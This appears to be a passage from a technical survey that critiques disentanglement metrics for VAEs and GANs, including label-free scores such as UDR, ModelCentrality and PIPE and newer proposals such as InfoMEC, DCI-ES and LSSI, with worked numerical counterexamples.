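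4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

In symbols, if $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of factor $i$ and $\Phi$ is that of the standard normal distribution, then

$$n_i=\Phi^{-1}\big(F_i(f_i)\big),\qquad n'=An,\qquad f'_i=F_i^{-1}\big(\Phi(n'_i)\big)$$

where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries.

Suppose an object's width and height are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and step 3 rotates by 45 degrees. Changing only the height then changes both new factors:

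| Width | Height | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The new factors are also independent and evenly spread. A program could draw them at random, convert them back to width and height, and render the object. It would produce the same images with the same frequency as a program that drew width and height directly, so it is impossible to tell from the images which program made them.

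Suppose a VAE stores width and height in separate latent dimensions. A supervised metric such as DCI disentanglement would give it a high score for the original factors and a lower one for the new factors. A label-free metric uses the same model and images in both cases, so it gives the same score. If that score is high, it is right only for the original factors.

The proof does not cover factors with a few separate values, such as shape in dSprites, but the same problem can arise with them. For example, if two independent yes-or-no factors are each "yes" half the time, replacing one with "the two answers agree" gives a new pair that is also independent, and each factor is still "yes" half the time.

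### Assumptions that rule out the second set

The theorem treats every program that produces the right images as equally plausible, but real data may have structure that makes some more plausible than others. Locatello and colleagues accept that disentanglement may still work in practice, under assumptions that bias a model towards solutions matching the true factors.

Simon and colleagues give one such set of assumptions. Besides their result for dependent factors, they prove that independent factors can be recovered if each changes the observation in a direction perpendicular to the effects of the others, at most one is normally distributed, and some technical conditions hold. In the example, suppose the observation is just the width and height. Changing one always moves the observation at right angles to changing the other. For the new factors, this is true only where $n_1$ and $n_2$ have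 the same size, so the assumption rules them out. The result allows at most one normal factor because, if width and height were both standard normal, the construction would be a plain rotation and the new directions would be perpendicular everywhere.

Perpendicular effects alone are not enough when the factors may be dependent. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position a model could describe by two coordinates along the sides or by a distance and an angle. Both descriptions have perpendicular effects. On a rectangular field, the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so some combinations of distance and angle are impossible. Requiring every combination to be possible therefore selects the coordinates along the sides. On a circular field, the same requirement would favour distance and angle.

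VAEs appear to have a built-in preference for perpendicular effects. Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace it to the encoder's noise, which is uncorrelated across latent dimensions. If the noise is allowed to be correlated, the objective no longer favours any orientation of the latent space. Simon and colleagues tested this by giving β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution and training it with ten seeds. The average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D.

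Researchers can score a model without factor labels by measuring how close its decoder's directions are to perpendicular. Rolinek and colleagues found that, among repeated runs of one β-VAE on dSprites, the models whose directions were closest to perpendicular had higher disentanglement scores. But as the ball example shows, an unwanted description can also score well on this measure.

### Training statistics as scores

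The easiest label-free scores to obtain are numbers that training already produces. Locatello and colleagues tested four of them on their benchmark models: the reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the value of the plain VAE objective and the total correlation of the noisy samples. They computed rank correlations between these scores and the supervised metrics on each data set. They found some correlations but no clear pattern, and concluded that choosing models this way was unlikely to work. On most data sets, IRS correlated more strongly with the training statistics than the other metrics did, but it agrees poorly with those metrics.

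Reconstruction error is a poor guide to disentanglement. If an encoder rotates its latent vectors and the decoder rotates them back, the error stays the same however badly the rotation mixes the factors. The relationship between reconstruction error and disentanglement can also change direction. Raising β may improve disentanglement while making reconstructions worse, but if β is too high, the model loses factors and both get worse. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023) found in *DAVA* that the correlation between reconstruction loss and the supervised metrics changed sign on a rendered version of MPI3D. A user without labels would not know whether to prefer a high or a low loss.

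### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, compare models with one another instead. They assume that disentangled models trained on the same data are alike, while each entangled model is entangled in its own way. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), works as follows:

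1. Train several models for each setting, such as each value of β, with different random seeds.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting.
3. For each pair, measure how similar every latent dimension of one model is to every dimension of the other, and reduce this table to a score.
4. Give each model the median of its pairwise scores.

The similarity in step 3 is either the size of the Spearman correlation or the size of the weight in a lasso regression that predicts one model's dimension from all of the other's. Ignoring signs means that a dimension can run from small to large in one model and from large to small in the other. The order of the dimensions doesn't matter either. If $R_{ab}$ is the similarity between dimension $a$ of one model and dimension $b$ of the other, the pair's score is

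$$\frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\left[\sum_b\frac{\max_a R_{ab}^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}}+\sum_a\frac{\max_b R_{ab}^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right]$$

The outer sums include only informative dimensions, those whose KL divergence from the prior exceeds 0.01. The two models have $d_1$ and $d_2$ informative dimensions, respectively.

Two models that encode the same factors in matching dimensions score 1. If each model has two informative dimensions and one model's dimensions are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, all four similarities are about 0.7 and the score is about 0.35. If one model encodes only the two positions and the other also encodes size, the pair scores 0.8, although neither model mixes factors.

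The formula can also give a poor model a high score. If every run encodes only horizontal position, every pair scores 1. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that models with fewer factors often score higher, and suggest comparing models that have the same number of informative dimensions. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020) also showed that UDR strongly favours representations with few dimensions, according to Estermann and Wattenhofer.

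Duan and colleagues tested UDR on the benchmark's 5,400 models for dSprites, Shapes3D and Cars3D. They compared it with supervised metrics only on dSprites and Shapes3D because they considered the Cars3D labels too incomplete. UDR's average rank correlation with BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG and DCI disentanglement was 0.54, and it rose to 0.60 when they also paired models with different settings. The four supervised metrics correlated with one another only slightly more, at 0.67 on average.

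The correlation between the lasso version and MIG ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, depending on the method, the data set and the choice of pairs. The number of pairs mattered less. For β-VAE on dSprites, the correlation with the BetaVAE metric rose from 0.51 with five partners per model to 0.61 with 45.

Where UDR and a supervised metric disagreed, the researchers inspected latent traversals and usually agreed with UDR. In one case, the FactorVAE metric scored a β-TCVAE model above a β-VAE model (0.774 against 0.751), while UDR ranked them the other way (0.444 against 0.607). The β-VAE model looked more disentangled. This is a fair objection to the FactorVAE metric, but a few examples that UDR's designers selected and judged are weak evidence that UDR is more accurate in general.

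UDR has the advantage of not requiring a list of factors. A model that stores colour as hue, saturation and brightness doesn't score lower because someone labelled the data in red, green and blue. But the runs still have to agree with one another. If half the runs stored colour one way and half the other, Duan and colleagues' formula would give lower scores to pairs from different halves, even though every model was disentangled.

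UDR also cannot find a single good model among many bad ones, because each model's score depends on the other models. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with the same hyperparameter setting when choosing a setting, and comparing models across all settings when choosing an individual model.

### ModelCentrality

Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019) similarly assume in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* that well-disentangled models should be close to an ideal model and therefore to one another. They designed their score, ModelCentrality, mainly for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones.

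ModelCentrality uses each model in turn as a substitute for the true factors. To compare model $i$ with model $j$, it generates images with model $j$, treats the latent values behind them as factor values, and encodes the images with model $i$. The FactorVAE metric then gives a score $A_{ij}$. Model $i$'s centrality is the average over all $N-1$ other models, in both directions:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{A_{ij}+A_{ji}}{2}$$

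The user picks the model with the highest score. Lin and colleagues checked the assumption that well-disentangled models are close to one another by sorting their dSprites models by the supervised FactorVAE metric. The best models were close to one another, and the worst were far from all the others.

They then applied the score to 76 models of their own type, InfoGAN-CR, and to FactorVAE models, using dSprites and 3DTeapots, a set of rendered teapots. For the InfoGAN-CR models on dSprites, they report a high rank correlation between ModelCentrality and the supervised metrics, and almost none for UDR. The models that each method selected on dSprites had these scores:

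| Models | Selection | FactorVAE metric | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-CR | UDR, lasso | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| InfoGAN-CR | ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| InfoGAN-CR | setting chosen with labels, average of 50 runs | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| FactorVAE | UDR, lasso | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| FactorVAE | ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

ModelCentrality clearly does better on the GANs. On the VAEs the differences are small, and UDR's choice has the higher MIG. The third row compares one good run picked by ModelCentrality with a setting picked using the labels, so it is not a like-for-like comparison.

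Lin and colleagues attribute UDR's weaker results partly to lasso, which has a parameter to tune and can miss curved relationships between two disentangled models. But ModelCentrality compares models using the FactorVAE metric, which can give a rotated representation a perfect score. ModelCentrality can therefore treat two models as identical when one mixes factors that the other separates.

### Shuffling the latent dimensions

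Estermann and Wattenhofer propose a label-free measure, PIPE (posterior indifference projection equivalence), that needs only one trained model. The idea is that if the factors are independent and each has its own latent dimension, combining dimensions from different images should give another plausible image, such as an object with the size from one image and the angle from another. In an entangled model, such combinations may decode to images unlike any in the data.

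To compute the score:

1. Encode and decode a set of images to obtain reconstructions.
2. Shuffle each latent dimension separately across the images, and decode the resulting vectors.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of decoded images.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples and report $2(1-\text{accuracy})$.

If the classifier can only guess, the score is 1. If it is always right, the score is 0.

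Estermann and Wattenhofer describe a perfect score as necessary for disentanglement but not sufficient. A model that encodes the new factors in the impossibility theorem can get a perfect score without being disentangled, because its dimensions are independent and shuffling them produces the same images as before. A decoder that outputs the same image for every latent vector also gets a perfect score. This happened with FactorVAE on the rendered version of MPI3D, where the average PIPE score was 0.99 and the average MIG was 0.02. Estermann and Wattenhofer therefore suggest using PIPE only to choose among models with satisfactory reconstructions.

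A disentangled model won't necessarily get a perfect score on the implemented version either. Instead of shuffling values, this version samples each latent dimension uniformly over its range, which worked slightly better. But VAEs push their latent values towards a normal distribution, so uniform sampling produces too many extreme values. Suppose a model encodes a single factor perfectly, with latent values spread normally over three standard deviations on either side of the mean. An ideal classifier would distinguish the real values from the sampled ones with about 69% accuracy, for a score of about 0.63.

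Estermann and Wattenhofer evaluated PIPE on 60 models per data set, half FactorVAE and half β-TCVAE. The data sets were Shapes3D, the rendered version of MPI3D, and AbstractDSprites, a variant of dSprites with coloured objects and backgrounds. PIPE correlated positively with DCI, MIG and the FactorVAE metric, and did so more consistently than UDR and ModelCentrality. UDR's correlation with the supervised metrics changed sign on MPI3D, and ModelCentrality did poorly on AbstractDSprites. The test may have put UDR at a disadvantage because each setting had only five seeds. If models were paired only within a setting, each could be compared with at most four others.

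They also criticise ModelCentrality for generating its test images from latent vectors drawn from the prior. A model's actual latent vectors may be distributed quite differently, so the other model may have to encode images unlike any it saw in training. Their most serious objection, which also applies to UDR, is that models with the same architecture may share a bias that leads them all to similar entangled representations.

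### When every run finds the same entangled code

Duan and colleagues base their assumption on the theory of Rolinek and colleagues and state that it applies to a "non-adversarial" data set. A linear VAE shows what can go wrong on other data. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) prove that a linear VAE performs principal component analysis under a simplified objective. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and gives each its own latent dimension.

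Suppose the data consist of two normally distributed factors, $a$ and $b$, recorded directly. Applying UDR's formula to different runs gives:

| Variances of $a$ and $b$ | Correlation | Directions that the runs find | Typical UDR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0 | $a$ and $b$ | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | a random rotation in each run | about 0.65 |

In the first row, the runs all learn the correct representation. In the second, they all learn the same entangled one, because the data vary most along $a+b$. In the third, the data vary equally in every direction, so the runs learn different representations even though the factors are independent.

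The other two label-free scores also fail on the second row. ModelCentrality is high because the runs match. PIPE with shuffling gives the entangled code a perfect score, because $a+b$ and $a-b$ are independent. It would give the disentangled code a lower score, because shuffling $a$ and $b$ separately breaks their correlation and produces combinations rare in the data.

Real VAEs are nonlinear, and Zietlow and colleagues show that they respond more to small-scale variation than to the overall spread of the data. But the second row resembles the code that Träuble and colleagues typically found in Shapes3D models trained on correlated size and angle. Runs that share this pattern would match one another well.

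Correlation isn't the only possible cause. Zietlow and colleagues altered dSprites and Shapes3D so that VAEs would tend to learn an entangled code, while keeping the factors independent and their values unchanged. They trained several β-VAEs and picked the most and the least disentangled. Then they trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that made it easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder from the disentangled one. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. As a control, they added random noise within the same limits.

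These are the average MIG scores over ten seeds on Shapes3D:

| Method | Original images | Added pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The noise did little harm, so the drop comes from the structure of the pattern. SlowVAE also failed, even though its designers had proved that it can identify the factors under their assumptions. It learns from sequences in which factors change only occasionally. PCL, which also learns from sequences but is not a VAE, was unaffected.

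Zietlow and colleagues did not measure how similar the altered runs were, so the experiment does not prove that UDR would have given these entangled models high scores. It does show that a small, consistent pattern in the images can stop most runs from aligning with the factors, and this pattern was designed to push them towards one particular entangled code. Computing UDR on these models would test the assumption directly.

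A user with unlabelled data could also compare different kinds of model instead of different seeds of one kind. PCL kept its score on the altered images while the VAEs' scores fell, so comparing PCL with a VAE would probably have revealed a disagreement that comparisons among VAEs could miss. However, PCL requires sequences, so this comparison cannot be used on unrelated images.

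## Proposing a new metric and checking it against known factors

Many of the failures described so far have led to proposals for replacement metrics. In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) argue that a good metric should work for supervised and unsupervised models, apply to real data, need no training of its own, give consistent results and agree with what people see in the images. Most of the proposals below train some kind of model, so they don't meet the third requirement.

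One of Do and Tran's own measures needs no labels. It measures the information about the data that one latent dimension holds and the others don't. The measure falls when two dimensions duplicate each other, but rotating two independent normal dimensions with equal variance and noise doesn't change it.

### Reasons for and against another metric

The old metrics have faults that careful reporting can't fix, so none of them gives researchers one sound number to report. The FactorVAE metric gives a perfect score to some representations that mix factors, MIG scores depend on the choice of bins, and DCI scores depend on the settings of its trees.

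But every new metric also adds a ranking that may disagree with the others. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, complain of a "plethora of approaches" and add three more scores, which they don't expect to be the final word. MIG and three metrics meant to repair it disagree on the code that stores an angle as its sine and cosine, for which Carbonneau and colleagues obtained 0.0 for MIG, 0.4 for JEMMIG, 0.6 for DCIMIG and 0.7 for MIG-sup. The four metrics weigh modularity and compactness differently, so none of these scores is necessarily wrong, but a reader who sees only one of them learns little.

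More metrics also give authors more chances to find one that favors their method. A method that is only as good as its rival will still score higher on at least one of three independent metrics 87.5% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, which lowers that figure.

### A factor stored as an exclusive-or

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, point out that most metrics examine latent dimensions one at a time. Their counterexample uses the exclusive-or of two yes-or-no values, which is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they match. A small version has two factors and three latent dimensions, the last of which is the exclusive-or of the factors:

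| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing either factor changes $z_3$, so the code is not modular. Yet $z_3$ alone carries no information about $f_1$, which is equally often 0 and 1 whatever the value of $z_3$. MIG is therefore 1, and so are DCI's disentanglement and completeness if the trees rely on $z_1$ and $z_2$. Deleting $z_1$ would not remove $f_1$ from the representation, because $z_2$ and $z_3$ together still determine $f_1$. Of the older metrics, IRS detects the problem, giving $z_3$ a score of 0 and the whole code 0.67.

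Mahon and colleagues propose two metrics. Both first pair each factor with a different latent dimension to maximize the total mutual information, much as MCC does with correlations.

- Single-neuron classification (SNC) sorts the paired dimension into bins, matches the bins to factor values and measures the accuracy $a$. The score is $\max\big(0,\frac{a-r}{1-r}\big)$, where $r$ is the accuracy expected by chance.
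- Neuron knockout (NK) trains a small neural network to predict the factor from all the dimensions and another to predict it from all except the paired one. The score is the difference in accuracy.

In the table above, NK is 0 for both factors, because removing $z_1$ or $z_2$ costs nothing.

The pairing addresses a second complaint, that older metrics can assign two factors to the same dimension. Suppose $z_1$ predicts both colour and shape with 75% accuracy and $z_2$ is noise. In a second model, $z_1$ is unchanged but $z_2$ predicts shape with 70% accuracy. Mahon and colleagues consider the second model better, because the only change it still needs is the removal of shape from $z_1$. SNC rises from 0.25 to 0.45, while MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13 and SAP from 0.25 to 0.15. They call the falls in MIG and SAP incorrect. That judgement is fair if the goal is one dimension per factor, but a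 measure of compactness should fall, as MIG does, because shape now occupies two dimensions.

On Shapes3D, a network that used all of a β-VAE's dimensions predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy, and NK was only 8 percentage points. Mahon and colleagues conclude that information spread over several dimensions is common in practice. This doesn't show that exclusive-or codes are common, because plain copies and linear mixtures also leave information in other dimensions. The network may also use the faint signals that Clapham and colleagues found in passive dimensions, even though the decoder can't use them.

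For validation, they used a task instead of another metric. They removed every image with a certain combination of shape and size, trained the model and a classifier on the rest, and tested whether the classifier could identify both properties in the removed images. Across six models and three data sets, accuracy correlated most strongly with SNC (0.85), followed by NK (0.72), MIG (0.57) and DCI disentanglement (0.46).

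The 18 results are weaker evidence than they appear, because nearly every model was at chance on dSprites and MPI3D. Most of the information comes from six models on Shapes3D, where SNC's correlation is again 0.85, only slightly above DCI completeness (0.82) and MIG (0.80). One of the six, a version of PartedVAE trained with some labels, scores highest on both SNC and the task. Without it, SNC's correlation is only about 0.4.

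### Exclusivity and InfoMEC

The Exclusivity Disentanglement Index (EDI), which Julka and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes both the factor–latent table and the formula that reduces it. Each entry is the mutual information between a factor and one dimension, divided by the information that all the dimensions together hold about the factor. A small neural network estimates the mutual information, so there are no bins. The formula takes the largest entry and subtracts the root mean square of the others:

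$$\text{exclusivity}=a_{\max}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq\max}a_i^2}$$

This measures modularity when applied to a column of the table and compactness when applied to a row. For the overall modularity score, EDI adds up the exclusivity of all the dimensions that serve the same factor, caps each sum at 1 and averages over factors. (The paper writes the cap as a maximum in one place and a minimum in another, but only a minimum would cap the sum at 1.) A separate explicitness score divides the joint information by the factor's entropy.

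InfoMEC, from Hsu and colleagues, also has three parts: InfoM for modularity, InfoE for explicitness and InfoC for compactness. It estimates mutual information from the distances between neighbouring samples and divides it by the factor's entropy. With $K$ factors and $d$ active dimensions,

$$\mathrm{InfoM}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\max_iR_{ij}}{\sum_iR_{ij}}-\frac1K}{1-\frac1K}$$

InfoC does the same with rows. InfoE measures how much a linear model reduces the uncertainty about each factor. Hsu and colleagues drop a continuous dimension if its range is less than a twentieth of the widest dimension's range, a rule they describe as a heuristic.

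The formulas can be compared on a single latent dimension:

| Formula | Entries 0.9 and 0.3 | Entries 1 and 1 | Entries 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | 0.89 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Exclusivity (EDI) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| InfoM | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0 | 0.57 |

The last two columns describe the same dimension with a shorter and a longer factor list, so the new formulas depend on the list just as the older ones do.

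The new ways of estimating the table are a clearer improvement, and the tests that show this don't depend on trusting an older metric. EDI's modularity and compactness stayed at 1 when Julka and colleagues encoded factors through steep curves, and they were less affected by added noise than DCI's were. Hsu and colleagues showed that the number of bins drastically changes InfoM and InfoC, while the number of neighbours hardly affects them. They also found that random forests can overstate DCI's disentanglement and completeness unless tree depth is tuned for accurate prediction.

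EDI's formula only partly corrects the score when one dimension holds two factors. In that case the ideal modularity score is 0, and EDI gave 0.43, compared with 0.57 for DCI and 0.75 for Modularity. EDI also divides by the total information, so when the representation barely contains a factor, the numerator and denominator are both small and estimation errors can dominate the ratio.

The checks on trained models are harder to interpret. Julka and colleagues ranked 45 FactorVAE and β-VAE models trained on Shapes3D and found that EDI correlated perfectly with Modularity and strongly with several other metrics. But they had just criticised Modularity for giving non-modular codes a score of 0.75. DCI correlated with almost none of the other metrics, and MIG correlated negatively with all of them except EDI's compactness score. They suggest that DCI may have needed more tuning.

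Hsu and colleagues compared InfoMEC with DCI and found rank correlations of 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. Plain autoencoders averaged 0.40 on InfoM and 0.12 on DCI disentanglement across four data sets. A model may therefore score 0.4 on InfoM without any disentangling penalty.

They also point out that modularity and compactness can't both be perfect when there are more active dimensions than factors, because if each dimension encodes only one factor, some factor must be encoded by at least two dimensions. They prioritize modularity, as does *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), which adopts InfoMEC.

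### DCI-ES and the effort of reading a factor

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the three DCI scores and adds two, size and explicitness. Size is the number of factors divided by the number of latent dimensions. Explicitness measures how complex a model has to be to recover the factors, while informativeness measures the accuracy of the best model of any complexity.

To compute explicitness, the user trains predictors of increasing capacity, such as forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plots the test loss of each. The score is

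$$E=1-\frac{\text{area between the curve and its lowest loss}}{\frac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell^b-\ell^*)}$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^b$ is the loss of a baseline guess and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss. Suppose there are three equally spaced capacities, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible loss is 0. Losses of 1, 0.5 and 0 give $E=0$, because the loss falls in a straight line as capacity grows. Losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 0.8.

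Losses of 1, 1 and 1 give a perfect explicitness score, because the simplest predictor does as well as any other when the representation contains no information about the factors. An explicitness score is therefore meaningless unless informativeness is reported with it.

The framework separates kinds of failure that a single score would combine. In theory, a code that mixes all the factors evenly and linearly scores 0 for disentanglement and completeness but 1 for informativeness and explicitness. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, if the predictor is linear and the code has as many dimensions as there are factors, perfect disentanglement, completeness and informativeness mean that the code has recovered the factors, except for their order and sign.

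The choice of predictor still matters a great deal. Here are the disentanglement scores on MPI3D:

| Representation | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| plain VAE | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 |

With random forests, the unprocessed image looks far more disentangled than the β-VAE's code. This is probably because, out of thousands of pixels, a forest can select a few that each help predict one factor. The result resembles the false positives that Joshi and colleagues found for codes with many extra dimensions.

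Eastwood and colleagues tested explicitness on 14 further tasks, using 30 representations from three kinds of autoencoder. Its correlation with average performance was 0.96 for linear predictors and 0.88 for shallow forests. Half of the tasks were to predict weighted sums of the factors, and the rest were to predict whether a factor was above its median. Part of the correlation follows from this choice of tasks, because a linear model that can predict the factors can also predict their weighted sums. The result shows that explicitness predicts how easily a simple model can use the factors, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of tasks.

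### The Latent Space Separation Index

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) proposes the Latent Space Separation Index (LSSI), which, unlike all these other repairs, doesn't need factor values. It relates latent dimensions to the features of the data, such as the columns of a table or the pixels of an image.

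A latent traversal supplies the numbers:

1. Encode a data point.
2. Move one latent dimension through a series of equally spaced values, usually 1,000, and keep the others fixed.
3. Decode every step and compute the variance of each output feature.
4. Average over the data points. This gives the association matrix $A$, where $A_{ki}$ states how strongly dimension $k$ changes feature $i$.
5. Train the model again, usually ten times in all, match up the dimensions of the different runs by the similarity of their rows, and average the matrices.

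With $p$ features, the index is

$$\mathrm{LSSI}=c_1c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i\big||A_{ki}|-|A_{ji}|\big|}{\sum_{k<j}\sum_i\big(|A_{ki}|+|A_{ji}|\big)}$$

The fraction compares every pair of dimensions. It is 1 if no two of them affect the same feature and 0 if all of them affect every feature equally.

The correction terms use only the strong entries, the $p$ largest in the matrix. The first, $c_1$, is the share of features with at least one strong entry, so a model that ignores half the features can't score above 0.5. The second lowers the score if one dimension does most of the work:

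$$c_2=\min\left\{\frac{K_{\text{eff}}-1}{K_{\max}-1},\,1\right\},\qquad K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k\pi_k^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is dimension $k$'s share of the sum of the strong entries, and $K_{\max}$ is the largest number of informative dimensions in any run. $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 2 if two dimensions split the sum equally. If one dimension accounts for the whole sum, $K_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 and the index is 0.

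The formula has a problem with unused dimensions. Suppose two dimensions affect all of four features equally:

| Rows of the matrix | LSSI |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| the same two rows, plus eight rows of zeros | 0.89 |

In the fraction, each pair of a used and an unused dimension counts as perfectly separated. With $m$ unused dimensions, the fraction in this example is $m/(m+1)$, and the correction terms stay at 1. Making the latent vector longer can therefore raise the score from the worst value to a good one.

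This affects the published results. In their appendix, Lang and colleagues also report the index for informative dimensions alone. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this restriction lowers the score of their own model, bfVAE, from 0.184 to 0.096 and its lead over the next-best model from 0.089 to 0.022. On gene-expression data, bfVAE loses first place to DIP-VAE-I.

### Rechecking the index on the 15-feature set

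Lang and colleagues used seven data sets, including wine measurements, football statistics and photographs of celebrities. Only two have known factors, and both are tables that they simulated themselves, one with 15 features and four factors and the other with 100 features and six factors. They report "a consistent monotonic relationship" between the index and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics. These are the results for the 15 features:

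| Model | LSSI | BetaVAE metric | FactorVAE metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.891 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.807 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.633 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| plain VAE | 0.544 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.498 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.366 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The index does not rank the models in the same order as either the BetaVAE metric or the FactorVAE metric. DIP-VAE-I is third on the index but last on the BetaVAE metric, and β-VAE is last on the index but third on the FactorVAE metric. This β-VAE is not typical, because its β of 0.03 gives a much weaker penalty than the plain VAE's. The index's rank correlation is 0.66 with the BetaVAE metric and 0.64 with the FactorVAE metric.

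With six models, about 9% of random orderings would reach a correlation of 0.66 or more. The agreement also comes entirely from the top two models, since the correlations among the other four are −0.20 and −0.32.

Some of the disagreement could be noise. On the FactorVAE metric, β-VAE leads DIP-VAE-I by only about one standard error. But on the BetaVAE metric, DIP-VAE-I trails the plain VAE by about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The index still agrees with each supervised metric about as well as the two agree with each other, since their correlation is only 0.64 on these models. This is a weaker claim than a monotonic relationship.

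Two variants give different correlations. The correlations are 0.89 and 0.46 if the user knows how many factors there are and restricts the comparison to the matching dimensions, but a user with unlabelled data can't do this. Lang and colleagues also offer a second association matrix, from a sparse linear regression that predicts each latent mean from the features, which gives correlations of 0.37 and 0.75.

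On the 100-feature set, bfVAE, FactorVAE and both DIP-VAEs score 1.00 on both supervised metrics. The plain VAE scores 0.99 and β-VAE scores far lower. The index also ranks these two last, which is consistent with the claim. But its scores for the other four models range from 0.874 to 0.940, and the supervised metrics can't confirm that order because they score all four the same.

A larger test would have taken little extra work. The supervised scores are averages over ten runs, while the index has one value per method because it is computed from the averaged matrix. Computing it separately for each run would have given 60 models to compare on each data set instead of six.

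### Overlapping pixels in dSprites

The index assumes that different factors change different features. This is reasonable for a table in which some columns depend on one factor and some on another, but it fails for position in dSprites.

Consider a perfect code with one dimension for horizontal position and one for vertical position, and suppose the shape is a square. Let $a(u)$ be the share of horizontal positions at which the square covers pixel column $u$, and let $a(v)$ be the corresponding share for pixel row $v$. After averaging over all images, the variance of the pixel at $(u,v)$ is

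$$a(u)\,a(v)\,[1-a(u)]\ \text{ for horizontal moves},\qquad a(u)\,a(v)\,[1-a(v)]\ \text{ for vertical moves}$$

Away from the edges, the square covers every row and column equally often, so the two expressions are the same. The rows of the association matrix are nearly identical, and this pair adds almost nothing to the index. A rotated code that used the two diagonals instead would also produce two similar rows, so the index could not distinguish it from the disentangled code.

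The regression matrix would do somewhat better. It would give the largest weights to pixels at the left and right for horizontal position, and to pixels at the top and bottom for vertical position. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the fraction for this pair would still be only about 1/3.

The index can be calculated exactly for XYSquares. The horizontal and vertical positions of one square affect the same set of pixels, while different squares appear in different colour channels. A perfect six-dimensional code has 15 pairs of dimensions, of which three overlap completely and 12 do not overlap at all, so the index is 0.8. On Shapes3D, floor hue and wall hue would separate well, but the object's hue, size and shape would not.

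Lang and colleagues didn't test any of these image sets, though all have known factors. Their highest scores on images were 0.184 for dig
images and 0.116 for celebrity images. They attribute low scores on real data to noise and complexity, but the overlap of pixels would be enough to explain the low scores on images. The index may still be useful for tables whose columns fall into separate groups.

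### Agreement with an old metric as evidence

Researchers propose a new metric because they distrust the old ones, but they often support it by showing that its scores correlate with the old metrics' scores. A strong correlation doesn't show that the new metric is better, since a copy of an old metric would correlate perfectly. If the correlation is weak, the new metric may have corrected a fault or introduced one, and the correlation alone isn't enough to determine which.

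Suppose the new metric has a rank correlation of $r_1$ with an old one, and the old one has a correlation of $r_2$ with the true order of the models. The new metric's correlation with the true order can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

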